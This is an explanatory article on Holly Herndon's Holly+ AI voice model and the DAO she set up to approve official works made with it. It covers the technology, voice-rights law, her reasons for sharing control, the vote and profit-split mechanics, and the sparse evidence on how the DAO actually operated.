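# The Holly+ DAO: Holly Herndon's collective governance of her AI voice

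## The Holly+ voice model and the terms needed to follow its governance

Holly+ is an AI model of the voice of Holly Herndon, an American composer who lives in Berlin. She calls it her "digital twin." She released it on 14 July 2021 for anyone to use. She also announced that a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) would decide which of the resulting works counted as official. A DAO is a group that votes and handles shared money through programs on a blockchain.

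Herndon sang in church choirs in East Tennessee before turning to electronic music, and she holds a doctorate from Stanford University's computer music center, according to Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*. Her partner, the British artist Mat Dryhurst, develops the projects with her. For her 2019 album *Proto*, they trained models on their own voices and those of her ensemble. Holly+ later let the public experiment with a similar technique.

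### How the model works

A voice model is a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the program until its output resembles the examples. Holly+ was trained on hours of Herndon's isolated vocals (her voice without accompaniment).

The first version ran in a web browser. A visitor uploaded an audio file of up to five minutes (The Line of Best Fit, *Holly Herndon launches new "digital twin" Holly+ with voice instrument tool*) and could download the result a few minutes later. *Caring Trouble and Musical AI* (Cotton and Tatar, 2023) describes the model as keeping the upload's pitches and rhythms and adding timbre from the training recordings. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes a trumpet from a clarinet when both play the same note at the same volume. Someone who uploaded a trumpet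 solo therefore got back its melody and timing in something like Herndon's voice.

Sampling, an older practice, reuses a piece of an existing recording in a new track, whereas a voice model produces sounds that the singer never made. Herndon named this newer practice "spawning," and HOLO's *Holly Herndon Demoes AI Voice Transfer* (2021) quotes her describing it as "21st century sampling."

Herndon built the browser tool with Never Before Heard Sounds, the music-software studio of Chris Deaner and Yotam Mann. She had been looking for collaborators on social media when Mann sent her one of her own videos with its sound turned into an orchestral passage. In The FADER's *Holly Herndon on the power of machine learning*, an interview from the day after the launch, she said she was most impressed that their model accepted polyphonic audio, in which many notes or instruments sound at once. Earlier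 systems usually handled only a single melodic line.

Herndon called Holly+'s output "scratchy" and said this made it easier for her to let anybody use the tool freely. She expected a more natural likeness to raise new questions about rights.

### The real-time version

Herndon and Dryhurst achieved that likeness within months. They worked with Voctro Labs, a Barcelona company, to train a model that converts a voice while the person is still singing, and presented it at Barcelona's Sónar festival in 2021. When Dryhurst tried it before the festival, Herndon heard her own voice singing with a trace of his British accent. In Document Journal's *Who does your voice belong to?* (2022), she said she had to leave the room because it was "too creepy."

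The timbre came from Herndon's recordings, but the words and much of their pronunciation, including the accent, came from Dryhurst. Anyone who performs through Holly+ supplies the words and pronunciation in the same way, and can have Herndon's voice sing things she would never choose to sing.

She later showed the effect in a TED talk, part of which NPR broadcast. A singer named Pher held two microphones. The audience heard his own voice through the first and Herndon's through the second, while she stood next to him with her mouth shut.

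Other tools followed the browser version. One turned typed text into speech. Another sang from written scores, and to train it Herndon sang a set of odd, nearly meaningless phrases that together contain every sound of spoken English. The software could then map those sounds onto other languages, so Holly+ sang in Catalan, German and Spanish, although Herndon does not speak Spanish. STARTS Prize's *Holly+*, the page of a European art and technology award that the project won, credits all the instruments jointly to Never Before Heard Sounds, Voctro Labs, and Herndon and Dryhurst's studio. In the Scientific American interview, Herndon names Voctro Labs as the partner on the real-time model.

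None of this required a blockchain. Dryhurst told Art Basel that training a machine to sing as Herndon was not novel, and that the new idea was giving the model to everybody. The crypto tools deal with what happens after the model is shared.

### The crypto terms, through a group of ten

Suppose ten people run a small recording studio. Each pays $100 into a shared fund, or treasury, and they want to decide together how to spend the $1,000.

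They need a record of who owns what and who voted how. One member could keep a spreadsheet, but the other nine would have to trust that member. Instead, they use a **blockchain**, a ledger of which many computers each keep a full copy. The computers add new entries in batches, and each batch contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. If anyone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match, and the altered copy differs from the others. Herndon chose Ethereum, a large public blockchain that can also run programs.

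A **token** is a unit that the ledger assigns to somebody's account. The ten members create ten tokens, keep one each, and agree that each token carries one vote. Such tokens are interchangeable, like coins of the same value, and on Ethereum they usually follow a technical standard called ERC-20. The VOICE token, which carries a vote in the Holly+ DAO, is a token of this kind, and its holders are the DAO's stewards. Because votes are counted by token rather than by person, a member who buys four others' tokens, if the rules allow sales, will have five of the ten votes.

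The fund sits in a **smart contract**, a program on the blockchain that carries out set rules. (A real fund would hold cryptocurrency, but dollars keep the arithmetic simple.) The group's contract pays out whenever the holders of at least six tokens vote yes. If somebody proposes a $300 microphone and seven members vote for it and three against, the program sends the seller $300, leaving $700 in the fund. No treasurer has to approve the payment or can block it, but the program cannot check whether the microphone arrives.

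Next, one of the ten records a song, and the group **mints** an NFT, a non-fungible token, for it. Unlike the ten voting tokens, this token is unique. It points to the recording and shows that the group's account issued the token. A collector buys it for $200. The members had already written a split into the contract, so the singer receives $150 and the treasury $50, which brings the treasury to $750. The collector now owns the certified edition of the song. Other people can still copy and listen to the file, and the sale doesn't transfer the copyright unless a separate agreement does so.

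The ten people, with their tokens, voting rules and treasury, make up a **DAO**, or decentralized autonomous organization. "Autonomous" means that code handles the bookkeeping and payments. People still have to judge whether a song is good, and to work out who owes tax on the treasury and whom a supplier should sue in a dispute. Herndon raised the tax problem in the FADER interview and pointed to a recent Wyoming law that allowed a DAO to become a legal entity similar to a limited liability company.

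### What the law protects

The Holly+ DAO votes on the use of Holly Herndon's AI voice, which is an unusual thing to govern, partly because of a gap in the law. Copyright covers a song and a particular recording of it, but not the voice. Any protection a voice has comes mostly from the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, which overlaps with what many countries call personality rights.

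The American case that Herndon cited at the launch arose from a 1985 series of nineteen Ford television commercials set to popular songs of the seventies. Ford's agency, Young & Rubicam, tried to hire the original singers, but Bette Midler's manager turned it down. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. A number of people who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing. The agency had a license for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture. A trial judge likened the agency's conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no legal principle that prohibited it.

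The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988). The court held that copyright did not protect Midler's voice, because a voice is not a work "fixed" in a lasting form. California's likeness statute did not apply either, because it forbids the unauthorized use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But California's judge-made law already treated taking a person's identity for profit as a wrong, and the court found that a voice is as much a part of identity as a face. It limited its rule to sellers who deliberately imitate the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000, and the appeals court upheld the award in *Midler v. Young & Rubicam Inc* (1991). The singer Tom Waits won a similar case over an imitation of his rasp in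 a Doritos commercial. FIRE, a free-speech organization, points out that courts have no hard test for when a voice is "widely known."

In her launch essay, quoted in Vice's *Holly Herndon Deepfaked Herself Into a 'Digital Twin'*, Herndon took such precedents to suggest that public figures would keep exclusive rights to the commercial exploitation of their vocal likeness. The holding in *Midler* is narrower. It helps a famous singer against an advertiser but does much less for an unknown singer. It also leaves open what happens when a musician releases an album in somebody else's voice, because the same opinion gives wide protection to uses with an "informative or cultural" purpose.

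Congress has not closed the gap as of late 2026. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes, AI imitations of real people, that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). That leaves state laws, which vary widely. In some states any use of a likeness can create liability, while others require a link to advertising, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In a 2025 case over AI clones of voice actors, a New York court rejected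 most of the copyright and trademark claims but allowed claims under the state's likeness statute to go ahead, National Law Review reported.

### Use and official use

Herndon gave everybody permission in advance to use Holly+ and reserved only official approval, whereas Midler had gone to court over a use she had refused. In her launch statement, in The FADER's *Holly Herndon announces new voice instrument and "digital twin" Holly+* (2021), Herndon spoke of reducing confusion "by establishing official approval." The next day she explained that people could make a piece with the tool, publish it and own it entirely, and she compared Holly+ to a free plug-in instrument for music software. Only people who wanted an officially approved version had to go to the DAO.

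Suppose two producers run their tracks through Holly+. One releases hers on a streaming service without asking anyone. The other submits his to the DAO, and the stewards approve it as an official work, with an NFT whose record leads back to the DAO's account. The first track is also legitimate, but it has no such record. In his interview with Yalcinkaya (2021), *Holly Herndon on vocal deep fakes and launching her digital twin Holly+*, Dryhurst called work without approval "bootleg." He explained that if Holly+ turned up somewhere "saying something strange," a listener could check whether the DAO had approved it.

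This kind of approval gives Herndon a way to disown an ugly use of the voice, though it cannot prevent one. Yalcinkaya overstates the check's reliability by calling it foolproof. Listeners can use a blockchain record to confirm that the DAO approved a given work, but they cannot tell from a missing record who made a track or with what software. The check also helps only those listeners who think to look.

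The extent of the free permission is less clear than Herndon's remarks suggest. Vice reported at the launch that people could release their Holly+ pieces freely but needed permission to exploit them commercially, which the token holders would vote on. The submission terms in Holly+ DAO's *Welcome to the Holly+ Zora Auction House!* are looser and agree with what Herndon told The FADER. Makers can still put a submitted work on an album or a streaming service, and they don't have to credit Holly+. Those terms are in Herndon's own words and are the better guide for an ordinary musician releasing a record, but a company that wanted to use Holly+ in a car commercial would still have been wise to ask permission.

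## Why Herndon wanted others to share control of her voice

Herndon explained her reasons in a July 2021 essay on Mirror, a publishing site built on crypto. In a line that Cotton and Tatar quote, she wrote that she wanted "to decentralize access, decision making and profits" from her digital twin. A singer could open up access and share the profits while still making every decision herself, so Herndon's wish to share decisions is harder to explain. Her offer covered only the digital twin, and she kept the exclusive right to use her physical voice as she liked during her lifetime.

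### An older interest in DAOs

Herndon's 2015 album *Platform* has a track called "DAO," though it doesn't involve token voting. In *Holly Herndon*, an interview published by Obrist and Denny (2023), she dates the track to 2014 and says she thinks she made it before Ethereum's release. It grew out of a performance in which a singer stood in a room in Oklahoma while loudspeakers around a New York audience made her voice and footsteps seem to move among the listeners. Rhizome's *Serial Experiments for a Better Future*, a review from the time, describes "DAO" as following the feet and voices of two performers.

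Herndon was drawn to DAOs by the prospect of working with people she might never meet, as she had on *Platform*. In *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst on the dreamy possibilities of decentralized collaboration* (Howard, 2021), Dryhurst described a DAO as a way for strangers online to make agreements with some trust that they won't be cheated. In the same interview, Herndon said that her voice had been under contract to her record label for ten years and that she expected similar contracts for AI models. She had researched vocal ownership for her doctorate, and said, "Our solution to that question was to share it." She called Holly+ a great opportunity to create an actual DAO.

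The couple had therefore been interested in DAOs for years before they had a voice model to govern. Their reasons may still be good, but each needs checking to see whether it justifies a DAO, or any vote at all.

### Permission in place of takedowns

"Vocal deepfakes are here to stay," Herndon wrote in her launch statement. If so, a singer can either fight the copies or invite them. Fighting them would mean what Herndon described to The FADER as an "IP war" of constant takedowns, which most people cannot manage without a team of lawyers. She also had the history of sampling in mind. The drummer Gregory Coleman played the six-second "Amen Break," which Document Journal calls the most-sampled piece of music in modern history. He died homeless and never received royalties for it. In its 2022 statement in Ars Electronica's *STARTS Prize Exhibition*, the project concluded from that era that attempts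 to limit what artists borrow will fail and that musicians need rules for credit and payment early on.

Herndon and Dryhurst call their approach "permissive IP" (intellectual property), a term they credit to their friend Jay Springett. The owner invites people to use a likeness and sets terms for sharing any profit, instead of forbidding use and then granting exceptions. Herndon told Vice that this seemed "cooler" to her than a "defensive DRM angle." DRM, or digital rights management, is software that locks files against copying. The approach does not reject ownership, and Dryhurst told Art Basel in 2024 that they were "not free-information ideologues."

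Banning voice imitation sometimes works, and where it fails, charging for permission is difficult too. A 2019 tool that imitated the psychologist Jordan Peterson shut down quickly after threats of legal action, as Vice recalls, and Midler and Waits both won in court. If a singer cannot enforce a ban, people can ignore her price as well. People pay for permission either because they fear the consequences of going without it or because official status gives them something a bootleg doesn't. Herndon relied on official status. Musicians who sold certified work through her auction shared the proceeds, while others used the voice for free, so the spread of copying did not raise money by itself.

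Broad permission also carries risks. Mundy (2026), in *Limits of AI-Generated Performance Licensing*, notes that the NCAA, the American college sports body, has claimed perpetual ownership of players' likeness rights, and asks what would happen if the holders of such rights used them to make deepfakes of the players or passed them to a third party that did. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, a critic of a federal licensing bill warns that people could unknowingly authorize the lawful use of their replicas in pornography. Herndon gave her permission knowingly and kept the power to withhold official approval, but she gave it to strangers before she could know what they would make.

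Performers can license their voices for AI use without a group vote. Before his death, James Earl Jones granted Lucasfilm the right to recreate his voice with AI so that the studio could keep using it for Darth Vader. ElevenLabs runs a marketplace that licenses recognizable voices, including Michael Caine's. Both arrangements, which TMCA describes in an article on trademark and publicity rights, rely on permission but give fans and fellow artists no say.

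### A voice that other people helped to form

Herndon's second reason for sharing control was that she saw her voice as communal. She told Obrist that it came from growing up in East Tennessee and then moving to California and Berlin. She called it "a collective instrument" that she performs as an individual. People learn to speak by imitating those around them, and pop singers imitate earlier pop singers. She told The FADER that she and Dryhurst set up the DAO to "reflect that communal ownership."

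In an interview with New Suns almost two years after the launch, Herndon extended the point from voices to public images. She had made portraits with CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures to words and had learned to represent "Holly Herndon" from material online. Most photographs of her on the internet are publicity shots, so CLIP's version of her looked like one. She reasoned that her public persona was a product of what other people thought of her, so "why not make governance of that persona more public?" She added that teams already run the personas of many pop stars, and that those teams are "pretty centralized, and mysterious."

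Herndon's account of how voices form is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish a right to vote. Everyone forms a voice partly by imitating others. If being imitated gave people a right to govern, a singer's neighbors and teachers could outvote her even if she wanted no voice model at all. Similarly, a novelist writes in a language that other people made, but those people get no vote on the ending. Herndon's own description includes the individual as well as the community, and the individual's part is a reason to leave the decisions with the singer.

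The communal origin of Herndon's voice also doesn't explain her choice of voters. The people who shaped her voice include the church choirs of her childhood, but she planned to give tokens to friends, family, supporters and artists who contributed to Holly+. Some of her family would belong to both groups, but a supporter who discovered her in 2020 had no part in how she learned to sing.

People who help shape Holly+ have a better claim to share control of it. Herndon told Obrist about a church in the Pyrenees with a large collection of Virgin Marys from around the world. The figure is always recognizable, often a mother with a shroud and a child, but people in each place have added their own idea of her. Herndon wanted people to submit their ideas of Holly+ in the same way, until the character was a collective creation. If a hundred musicians gave a character its songs and history, their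 work would earn them a stake in what it does next, much like the stake members have in a band. That stake would not extend to Herndon's natural voice.

Because voices have a communal origin, Herndon has a decent reason to offer other people a share in governing hers. But that origin would not have given them grounds to complain if she had kept full control.

### Copies and the certified original

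The essay also made an economic case. Herndon expected free use of her voice to raise the value of her own work, and she cited a principle called "My Collectible Ass", which holds that the more people see or hear a work, the more its certified original is worth.

The name comes from *My Collectible Ass*, an essay by the media theorist McKenzie Wark (2017). Wark suggested that artists who want to sell digital files to collectors should let them be copied instead of locking them. Very few works have images that spread widely, so being widely copied is a kind of rarity, and future collectors might prize "owning the thing that everybody else has." Her most extreme example was Tino Sehgal, whose works consist of people following his instructions. He allows no official photographs and sells the works by spoken contract in front of lawyers and witnesses. Buyers get little besides a claim to own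 something that the art world talks about.

Wark had performed in two of these works. She reports that she once tried to make her own ass collectible by telling two art critics that all of Sehgal's performers had his signature tattooed on their behinds. She offered to show them hers, but they declined.

The idea reached crypto art almost at once. According to Outland, the artist Rhea Myers cited Wark's essay that same year in her own essay about tokens. Zora, the NFT marketplace that hosted the Holly+ auctions, also advocated the principle and had an obvious interest in it. Wark later made the connection to blockchains herself in *Art is Property* (2023), where she calls the blockchain "automated provenance," meaning an automated record of where a work came from and who has owned it. Her example is Maurizio Cattelan's banana taped to a wall, which sold in three editions for a reported $120,000.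 The price covered a certificate but not the banana or the tape.

The hope for Holly+ was that people would make tracks with the free tool, and the tracks would make the voice better known. Collectors would then pay more for the NFTs of official works, and part of that money would fund new tools that people could use to make more tracks.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that free tracks add value to the official ones. Wark's examples involve copies of a single work, and a photograph of Cattelan's banana directs people back to the original. A Holly+ track that a stranger puts online is a new song, so it may advertise Herndon's voice, but it does not lead people to a certified song by a different musician. In Zora Zine's *Holly Herndon for One for All* (2021), Herndon said only that bootlegs can add value "in some cases."

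Copies can also lower the value of the original when buyers can use them instead. A producer who needs a chorus in Herndon's voice, and can make one for free, has less reason to hire her. The problem grows as the models sound more like her, because a natural imitation is a much better substitute for a singer than a scratchy one. The number of copies may matter too. Herndon told New Suns that people surrounded by "infinite derivative media" may start to look for artists who are harder to imitate. That would help her next album, but it would do little for the fiftieth approved Holly+ track, because that track is also derivative media.

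Even where the principle holds, it needs only a certifier whom collectors trust. Herndon could have signed the official works alone.

### When nobody checks the record

The project's 2022 statement says that people can "easily" dismiss an offensive or uncharacteristic piece if the stewards have not approved it. This only works if someone already suspects the piece. In the week Holly+ came out, *Roadrunner*, a documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, drew controversy because its director had used an AI imitation of Bourdain's voice. A public register of approved uses would have been little help to the audience, because people watching a documentary about a man expect to hear him speak and have no reason to look anything up.

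A record can protect listeners who never check it if someone else does. One journalist who checks a scandalous clip can inform thousands of readers, and a streaming service could check tracks automatically and label them. But a missing entry proves little, because Herndon let everyone release Holly+ tracks without asking. If she had required people to register every use, a missing entry would have been good reason for suspicion, but she would have given up the free experimentation she wanted.

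Herndon can still disown an ugly track by pointing to the record of approved works, though a list of those she had approved on her own would do just as well.

### After her death

Herndon's last argument is about what happens to her voice after she dies. She told The FADER that a voice model can give the dead "entirely new phrases" that they might not have approved of when alive. By default, whoever inherits the rights will decide which phrases are acceptable, and the founding essay raises the concern that the rights could pass to "someone less familiar with the values and standards" of her work. She expected stewards to do better because she could choose people who knew her and they would have a stake in the voice's reputation. She told Zora Zine that the DAO could be "a trusted group of people" who would look after the voice when she was no longer around.

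Cotton and Tatar don't object to Herndon preferring a group to an heir, but they doubt that a group would preserve her standards. They ask how stewards a hundred years from now could honor her wishes when nobody alive remembers her and ideas of what is offensive or artistically worthwhile may have changed. The scheme also rewards attention, and they worry that stewards who profit from sales might approve a use because it is scandalous.

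Great-grandchildren will not remember Herndon either, so the passage of time is as much a problem for heirs as for stewards. The doubt about money is more damaging, although Cotton and Tatar overstate it. They describe the profits as going to the stewards, but under the announced design the DAO's share went into a treasury for new tools. That reduces the stewards' temptation to approve scandalous but lucrative uses of her voice. It equally reduces the incentive that was supposed to make them better guardians than heirs, because both depend on how much the stewards stand to gain from the voice.

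Herndon's comparison is also a little unfair to heirs. She could name an executor who knows her work and leave written instructions. Assange DAO, a group formed around the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, even made his family the guardian of his values, letting their representative, Gabriel Shipton, veto proposals that conflicted with them.

A DAO may also not last long enough to be anyone's guardian. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* traces how a flagship platform for DAOs grew and was then abandoned within about a decade of the term's appearance. Simon Hudson, who belongs to a DAO that manages Botto, an "autonomous AI artist" whose NFTs have sold for millions, told Weiss (2026) that DAOs were "certainly not" dead, but agreed that a lot of people had "been burned by them." A group that has to protect a singer's reputation for fifty years needs members who stay involved after the excitement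 fades.

### What Herndon could have done alone

Herndon's arguments about the spread of copying, the value of originals and the dismissal of fakes support permission, payment and certification, but they are not reasons to hold a vote. She could have released the same free tool, judged the submissions herself, published a list of the ones she approved and paid their makers the same share. Musicians would have had the same permission, collectors would have had the same kind of certified original, and listeners would have had a list to check.

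Once Herndon dies, she can no longer judge submissions herself. Unlike a single heir, a group can replace members who die or lose interest. This is her best argument for shared control as such, though a few people who know her music well would be enough, and some of them could be relatives. The communal argument adds a reason to invite the musicians who develop the character of Holly+.

Herndon's comments to Vice also suggest a practical reason. She liked the idea of many different Holly albums and of being "in a band with 10,000 people." No one person could review everything that many people made, so she would have to delegate. But she told Zora Zine that she was not sure how she felt about an audience having that much power. She saw a "pitfall of trying to please the crowd" and wanted to keep some quality control over her own output. She kept the right to veto official uses of her voice,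 though she has said she may never do so.

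## How works were approved and the money divided

Only Herndon had a veto. Everyone else needed a VOICE token to have a say in official uses of her voice, and the project did not sell these tokens to the public. Herndon promised in the founding essay, in a line Cotton and Tatar quote, to "airdrop" them, which means sending them to people's accounts for free. They would go to collectors of her art, friends and family of the project, and artists selected to make new work with the voice. She told Vice that she needed voters who "understand who I am and what I represent."

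### Who held the votes

The day after the launch, Herndon told The FADER that the DAO was starting with herself and Dryhurst, their management team from the record label RVNG, and Deaner and Mann, who had built the browser tool. Any artist whose work the DAO accepted would be invited to join, so each accepted submission could add a voter. She expected to add other ways to join later, and said the mechanics were still "in process."

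The Holly+ auction site omits some rules that would decide a close vote: how many tokens a steward holds, how many stewards must take part, and what majority a work needs. Herndon refused to hold a public sale of tokens, but that does not settle whether a steward could sell one later, as holders of ordinary ERC-20 tokens can.

Herndon described her veto in Orozco's *A Q&A with Holly Herndon*, the New Suns interview from almost two years after the launch. She could block an official use that the stewards wanted, but the veto did not let her approve a work they had rejected. Neither Vice's launch report nor the auction site mentions the veto, so a musician who relied on them in August 2021 would not have known about it. Herndon said she might never use it, which suggests that she had not used it by the time of the interview.

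### One song, from submission to auction

Suppose a musician called Marta runs an accordion tune through Holly+, adds drums, and wants the result to be an official work. She submits it through the Holly+ DAO's auction site. She has to own what she submits, which could be a problem for covers, such as the version of Dolly Parton's "Jolene" that Herndon's voice model sang for Document Journal. Submitting the track gives the DAO the right to mint it as an NFT.

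The stewards then vote. Resident Advisor (2021) reported on launch day that they would judge whether a work would "contribute to the value of the voice." On the auction site, Herndon promised priority to the most creative uses and told people to "make something crazy!" A crazy track might well damage the voice's reputation, so the stewards would sometimes have to choose between these standards. Resident Advisor expected the DAO to license only a small portion of what people made. There was no quota, and Herndon wrote on the auction site that the DAO might approve 1,000 works or five, depending on their quality.

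If the stewards approve Marta's song, the DAO mints it as a "1/1" NFT, with only one certified edition. Every approved work of the season goes onto the same custom smart contract, which the DAO planned to seal on the day of the final auction. Nobody could add a work after that, so collectors would know the exact size of the set. Many NFT collections of the time consisted of thousands of pictures that a program had assembled at random. Herndon contrasted her plan with those collections because the variety in her set would come from people.

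Marta's NFT then goes to auction on Zora. After the season's sales, the stewards vote on how to spend the treasury's share on tools for season 2. Dryhurst told Yalcinkaya that they could pay for new tools or hire people to improve the voice.

Under the auction site's rules, the stewards approved individual works rather than artists, so Marta would have to submit her next song too if she wanted it to be official. Document Journal, however, described the DAO as licensing the voice to approved artists.

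### The split in numbers

Suppose the auction of Marta's song makes a profit of 2 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. Marta gets half, the treasury gets 40 percent, and Herndon gets 10 percent for the use of her likeness. If the collector later resells the NFT for 5 ETH, the three split a 10 percent royalty, or 0.5 ETH, in the same proportions.

| Recipient | Share | First sale (2 ETH profit) | Resale for 5 ETH (0.5 ETH royalty) |
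|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 50% | 1 ETH | 0.25 ETH |
| DAO treasury | 40% | 0.8 ETH | 0.2 ETH |
| Herndon | 10% | 0.2 ETH | 0.05 ETH |

Marta has now earned 1.25 ETH from the NFT, the treasury 1 ETH and Herndon 0.25 ETH. The collector keeps the other 4.5 ETH from the resale, before any fees.

The first division applies to profit, not the winning bid, so the recipients share what remains after costs. The auction site does not list those costs, though minting on Ethereum normally involves a network fee. The split covers only the NFT, not any streaming income from the same song.

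### Conflicting accounts of the terms

Published descriptions differ on who received the 40 percent. Vice and Resident Advisor reported at the launch that it would go to the DAO's members. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (Tatar, Ericson et al., 2024) also describes token holders as sharing in the profits. The reporters had some basis for this, because Resident Advisor quotes a sentence from Herndon's essay in which profits go to artists, DAO members "and a treasury to fund further development of the tools."

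The day after the launch, though, Herndon told The FADER that the DAO's income would pay for more Holly+ tools and that the project was not really about financial gain. The auction site assigns the whole 40 percent to the treasury. Dryhurst gave Yalcinkaya the same account in August 2021, and it also appears in the project's 2022 statement for the STARTS Prize. The evidence therefore better supports the treasury as the recipient for season 1. Herndon may at first have meant to pay stewards as well, but none of these sources records such a payment.

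Under the treasury rule, stewards received no money themselves but could vote on how to spend the treasury's full 0.8 ETH from Marta's first sale. If 200 stewards had divided it equally, each would have received only 0.004 ETH, or about $12 at $3,000 per ether, a typical price in August 2021.

Vice's report that commercial use needed permission also conflicts with the auction site, which lets Marta release her song without asking. Herndon told The FADER that she and Dryhurst had thought for a long time about whether to require people to ask before releasing tracks on Spotify. They decided not to because they wanted people to use the voice, and she said they were not trying to collect royalties that way.

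Vice's reporter may have been thinking of licensing deals with companies. In the sentence Resident Advisor quotes, Herndon says DAO members approve "the best artworks and license opportunities," and Vice also reported that the stewards make decisions about licensing agreements. That reading would mostly reconcile the two accounts, although Vice's wording also covers ordinary works.

In a 2024 conversation published by Art Basel, Dryhurst described the split more simply, as sharing profits from any media made with the voice "50-50 back to Holly." That is correct if he was counting Herndon's 10 percent and the treasury's 40 percent together. Herndon had used the same shorthand at the launch, when she described a split between the artist and the DAO. But the treasury's money was for tools, and stewards were supposed to vote on it, so it was not Herndon's income. Dryhurst's "any media" is also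 too broad, because the auction rules did not require makers to share profits from songs they simply released.

### What approval controlled

Approval determined only whether a work was official. Cotton and Tatar add that the stewards had no say in how the Holly+ model developed, because Herndon and Never Before Heard Sounds had already settled its design.

They are right about the first model, but they leave out the treasury. Stewards who choose which tools to fund have some influence over what Holly+ becomes, even if they never work on its code. It is unclear whether they ever had enough money to use that influence. The text-to-speech tool was already out by 27 August 2021, when Yalcinkaya's interview appeared. According to the auction site earlier that month, the sale of submitted works was still a few weeks away, so those sales are unlikely to have paid for the tool. The real-time voice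 followed at Sónar that year, and the project credits the European Commission's STARTS program with supporting the performance.

### Season 1

Herndon reported 18.5 requests per second to her server soon after the launch, and 1,000 finished transformations within an hour. The second figure is more useful, because a request can be as little as somebody opening the page. Vice reported that musicians also asked her whether they could make whole Holly+ records. This shows demand for a free instrument, but not how many people wanted official status for what they made.

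The call for submissions was open by 11 August, when XLR8R's *Web3 Weekly Wrap* covered the project. Season 1 was to begin with the auction of the first two Holly+ NFTs, which were machine learning models of Herndon's speaking voice and her raw singing voice. The buyers were bidding on certified editions of the models. Anybody could already use Holly+ for free, so XLR8R's description of Herndon as auctioning off the use of her voice is misleading.

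Herndon later told Orozco that the first release of Holly+ songs came from musicians who used her timbre to make works she "would never have created." She did not name the songs. In January 2022, Document Journal still described the DAO as overseeing the voice and the auction house as operating.

By the summer of 2022, artists had sold 70 works made with Holly+, according to the project's STARTS Prize statement. Ars Electronica's *STARTS Prize of the EU Commission for Holly Herndon* (2022), a press release from 13 July, repeats the number but probably took it from the project, so it is not independent confirmation. If all 70 were official works, the stewards had approved at least that many, and possibly more, since some approved works may not have sold. Without the number of submissions, it is impossible to tell how selective the stewards were.

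The project also stated that "hundreds of people" held part of the governance. That is far more than the handful who started the DAO, and accepted artists cannot account for all of them unless many of the works had several makers. Most of the stewards probably received their tokens as collectors, friends or supporters. The figure counts people who could vote, and a DAO with hundreds of token holders may have only a dozen who vote regularly.

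### The prize and the Helsinki performance

Holly+ won one of the two grand prizes in the 2022 STARTS Prize, which drew 1,499 entries from 96 countries. The award, for artistic exploration, came with 20,000 euros. The five jurors praised the combination of a new voice instrument, a creative platform and "a test of a decentralized and cooperative economic model." They thought the model could change who holds power over copyright in the music industry, and they admired the project for raising the question of what it means to own a voice.

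The jury rewarded an idea and its possible influence, which was the purpose of the prize. The jury's published statement does not discuss particular votes or payments. STARTS already knew the project because it had supported the first Holly+ performance the year before.

That year, at the Helsinki Festival, Sam Fuller-Smith performed in Herndon's voice for an hour, accompanied by Ryan Norris and the Philomela choir. Herndon called it a "semi-autobiographical performance as me" and told Orozco that she found it very touching to watch. The performance is good evidence that other people could perform as Holly+ in public, but weaker evidence about the DAO, because Herndon did not mention whether the stewards had voted on it.

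### Herndon's verdict after two years

Herndon told Orozco that without the DAO, the experiment would have been "prohibitively expensive," because contracts and revenue splits would have required manual work that she and Dryhurst had no capacity to do. Seventy sales with three recipients each would have required 210 payments, not counting resales.

She also liked that membership was fluid and that the stewards could organize themselves if they wanted to. In 2021 she had wanted voters who understood who she was, but by 2023 many of the stewards were people she had never met. She believed they shared an interest in looking after her voice.

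Herndon was "really happy with the first experiment," but she thought it would take time to learn whether a DAO was the best structure for the job. She did not give an example of a difficult vote or a tool the treasury had paid for. She said she was not yet sure how she felt about other people performing as her.

### The missing figures and the DAO's present status

The most important missing number is the income from sales. Neither the project's prize statement nor Ars Electronica's press release gives a price for any of the 70 works. If each had made a profit of 0.1 ETH, the treasury would have received 2.8 ETH, or about $8,400 at $3,000 per ether, which might pay a developer for a few weeks. At 2 ETH each, it would have received 56 ETH, or about $168,000, which could fund a substantial new tool. Whether sales could keep paying for new tools, as Herndon hoped, depends on which figure is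 closer to the actual income.

The same two accounts also leave out turnout, the number of works that stewards rejected, and what the treasury bought. The project promised "much more" in the year after the prize. Herndon did not mention a season 2 to Orozco in 2023, though there may have been one.

Whether the DAO still operates in late 2026 is also unclear. Dryhurst did not mention its votes in the 2024 conversation. In her more recent interview with Scientific American, Herndon spoke of Holly+ as a project "we did" around 2021 and did not mention the DAO, though nobody asked her about it. Some of the missing figures may be recoverable, because Ethereum publicly records sales and token transfers, and anyone with the Holly+ contract addresses could add them up. The votes may be harder to recover, since many DAOs count theirs off the blockchain to avoid fees.

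## Whether the DAO shared power, and whether it needed crypto

A project can separately share the power to admit members, set the agenda, make decisions, and overrule them. Herndon shared some of these powers much more than others. Even a full list of the Holly+ votes would not show how much power the stewards had, because people can vote often on questions that someone else has chosen.

### A critique from public documents

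Cotton and Tatar, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used only public information about Holly+ to see what an outsider could learn and what stayed hidden. They used a method from the theorist Donna Haraway to sort the material into a map of twelve "dimensions," such as labor, money and technology. Then they compared it with two sets of principles for handling data fairly. They did not examine any votes, so their findings concern the DAO's design and how openly Herndon explained it, not how the stewards behaved.

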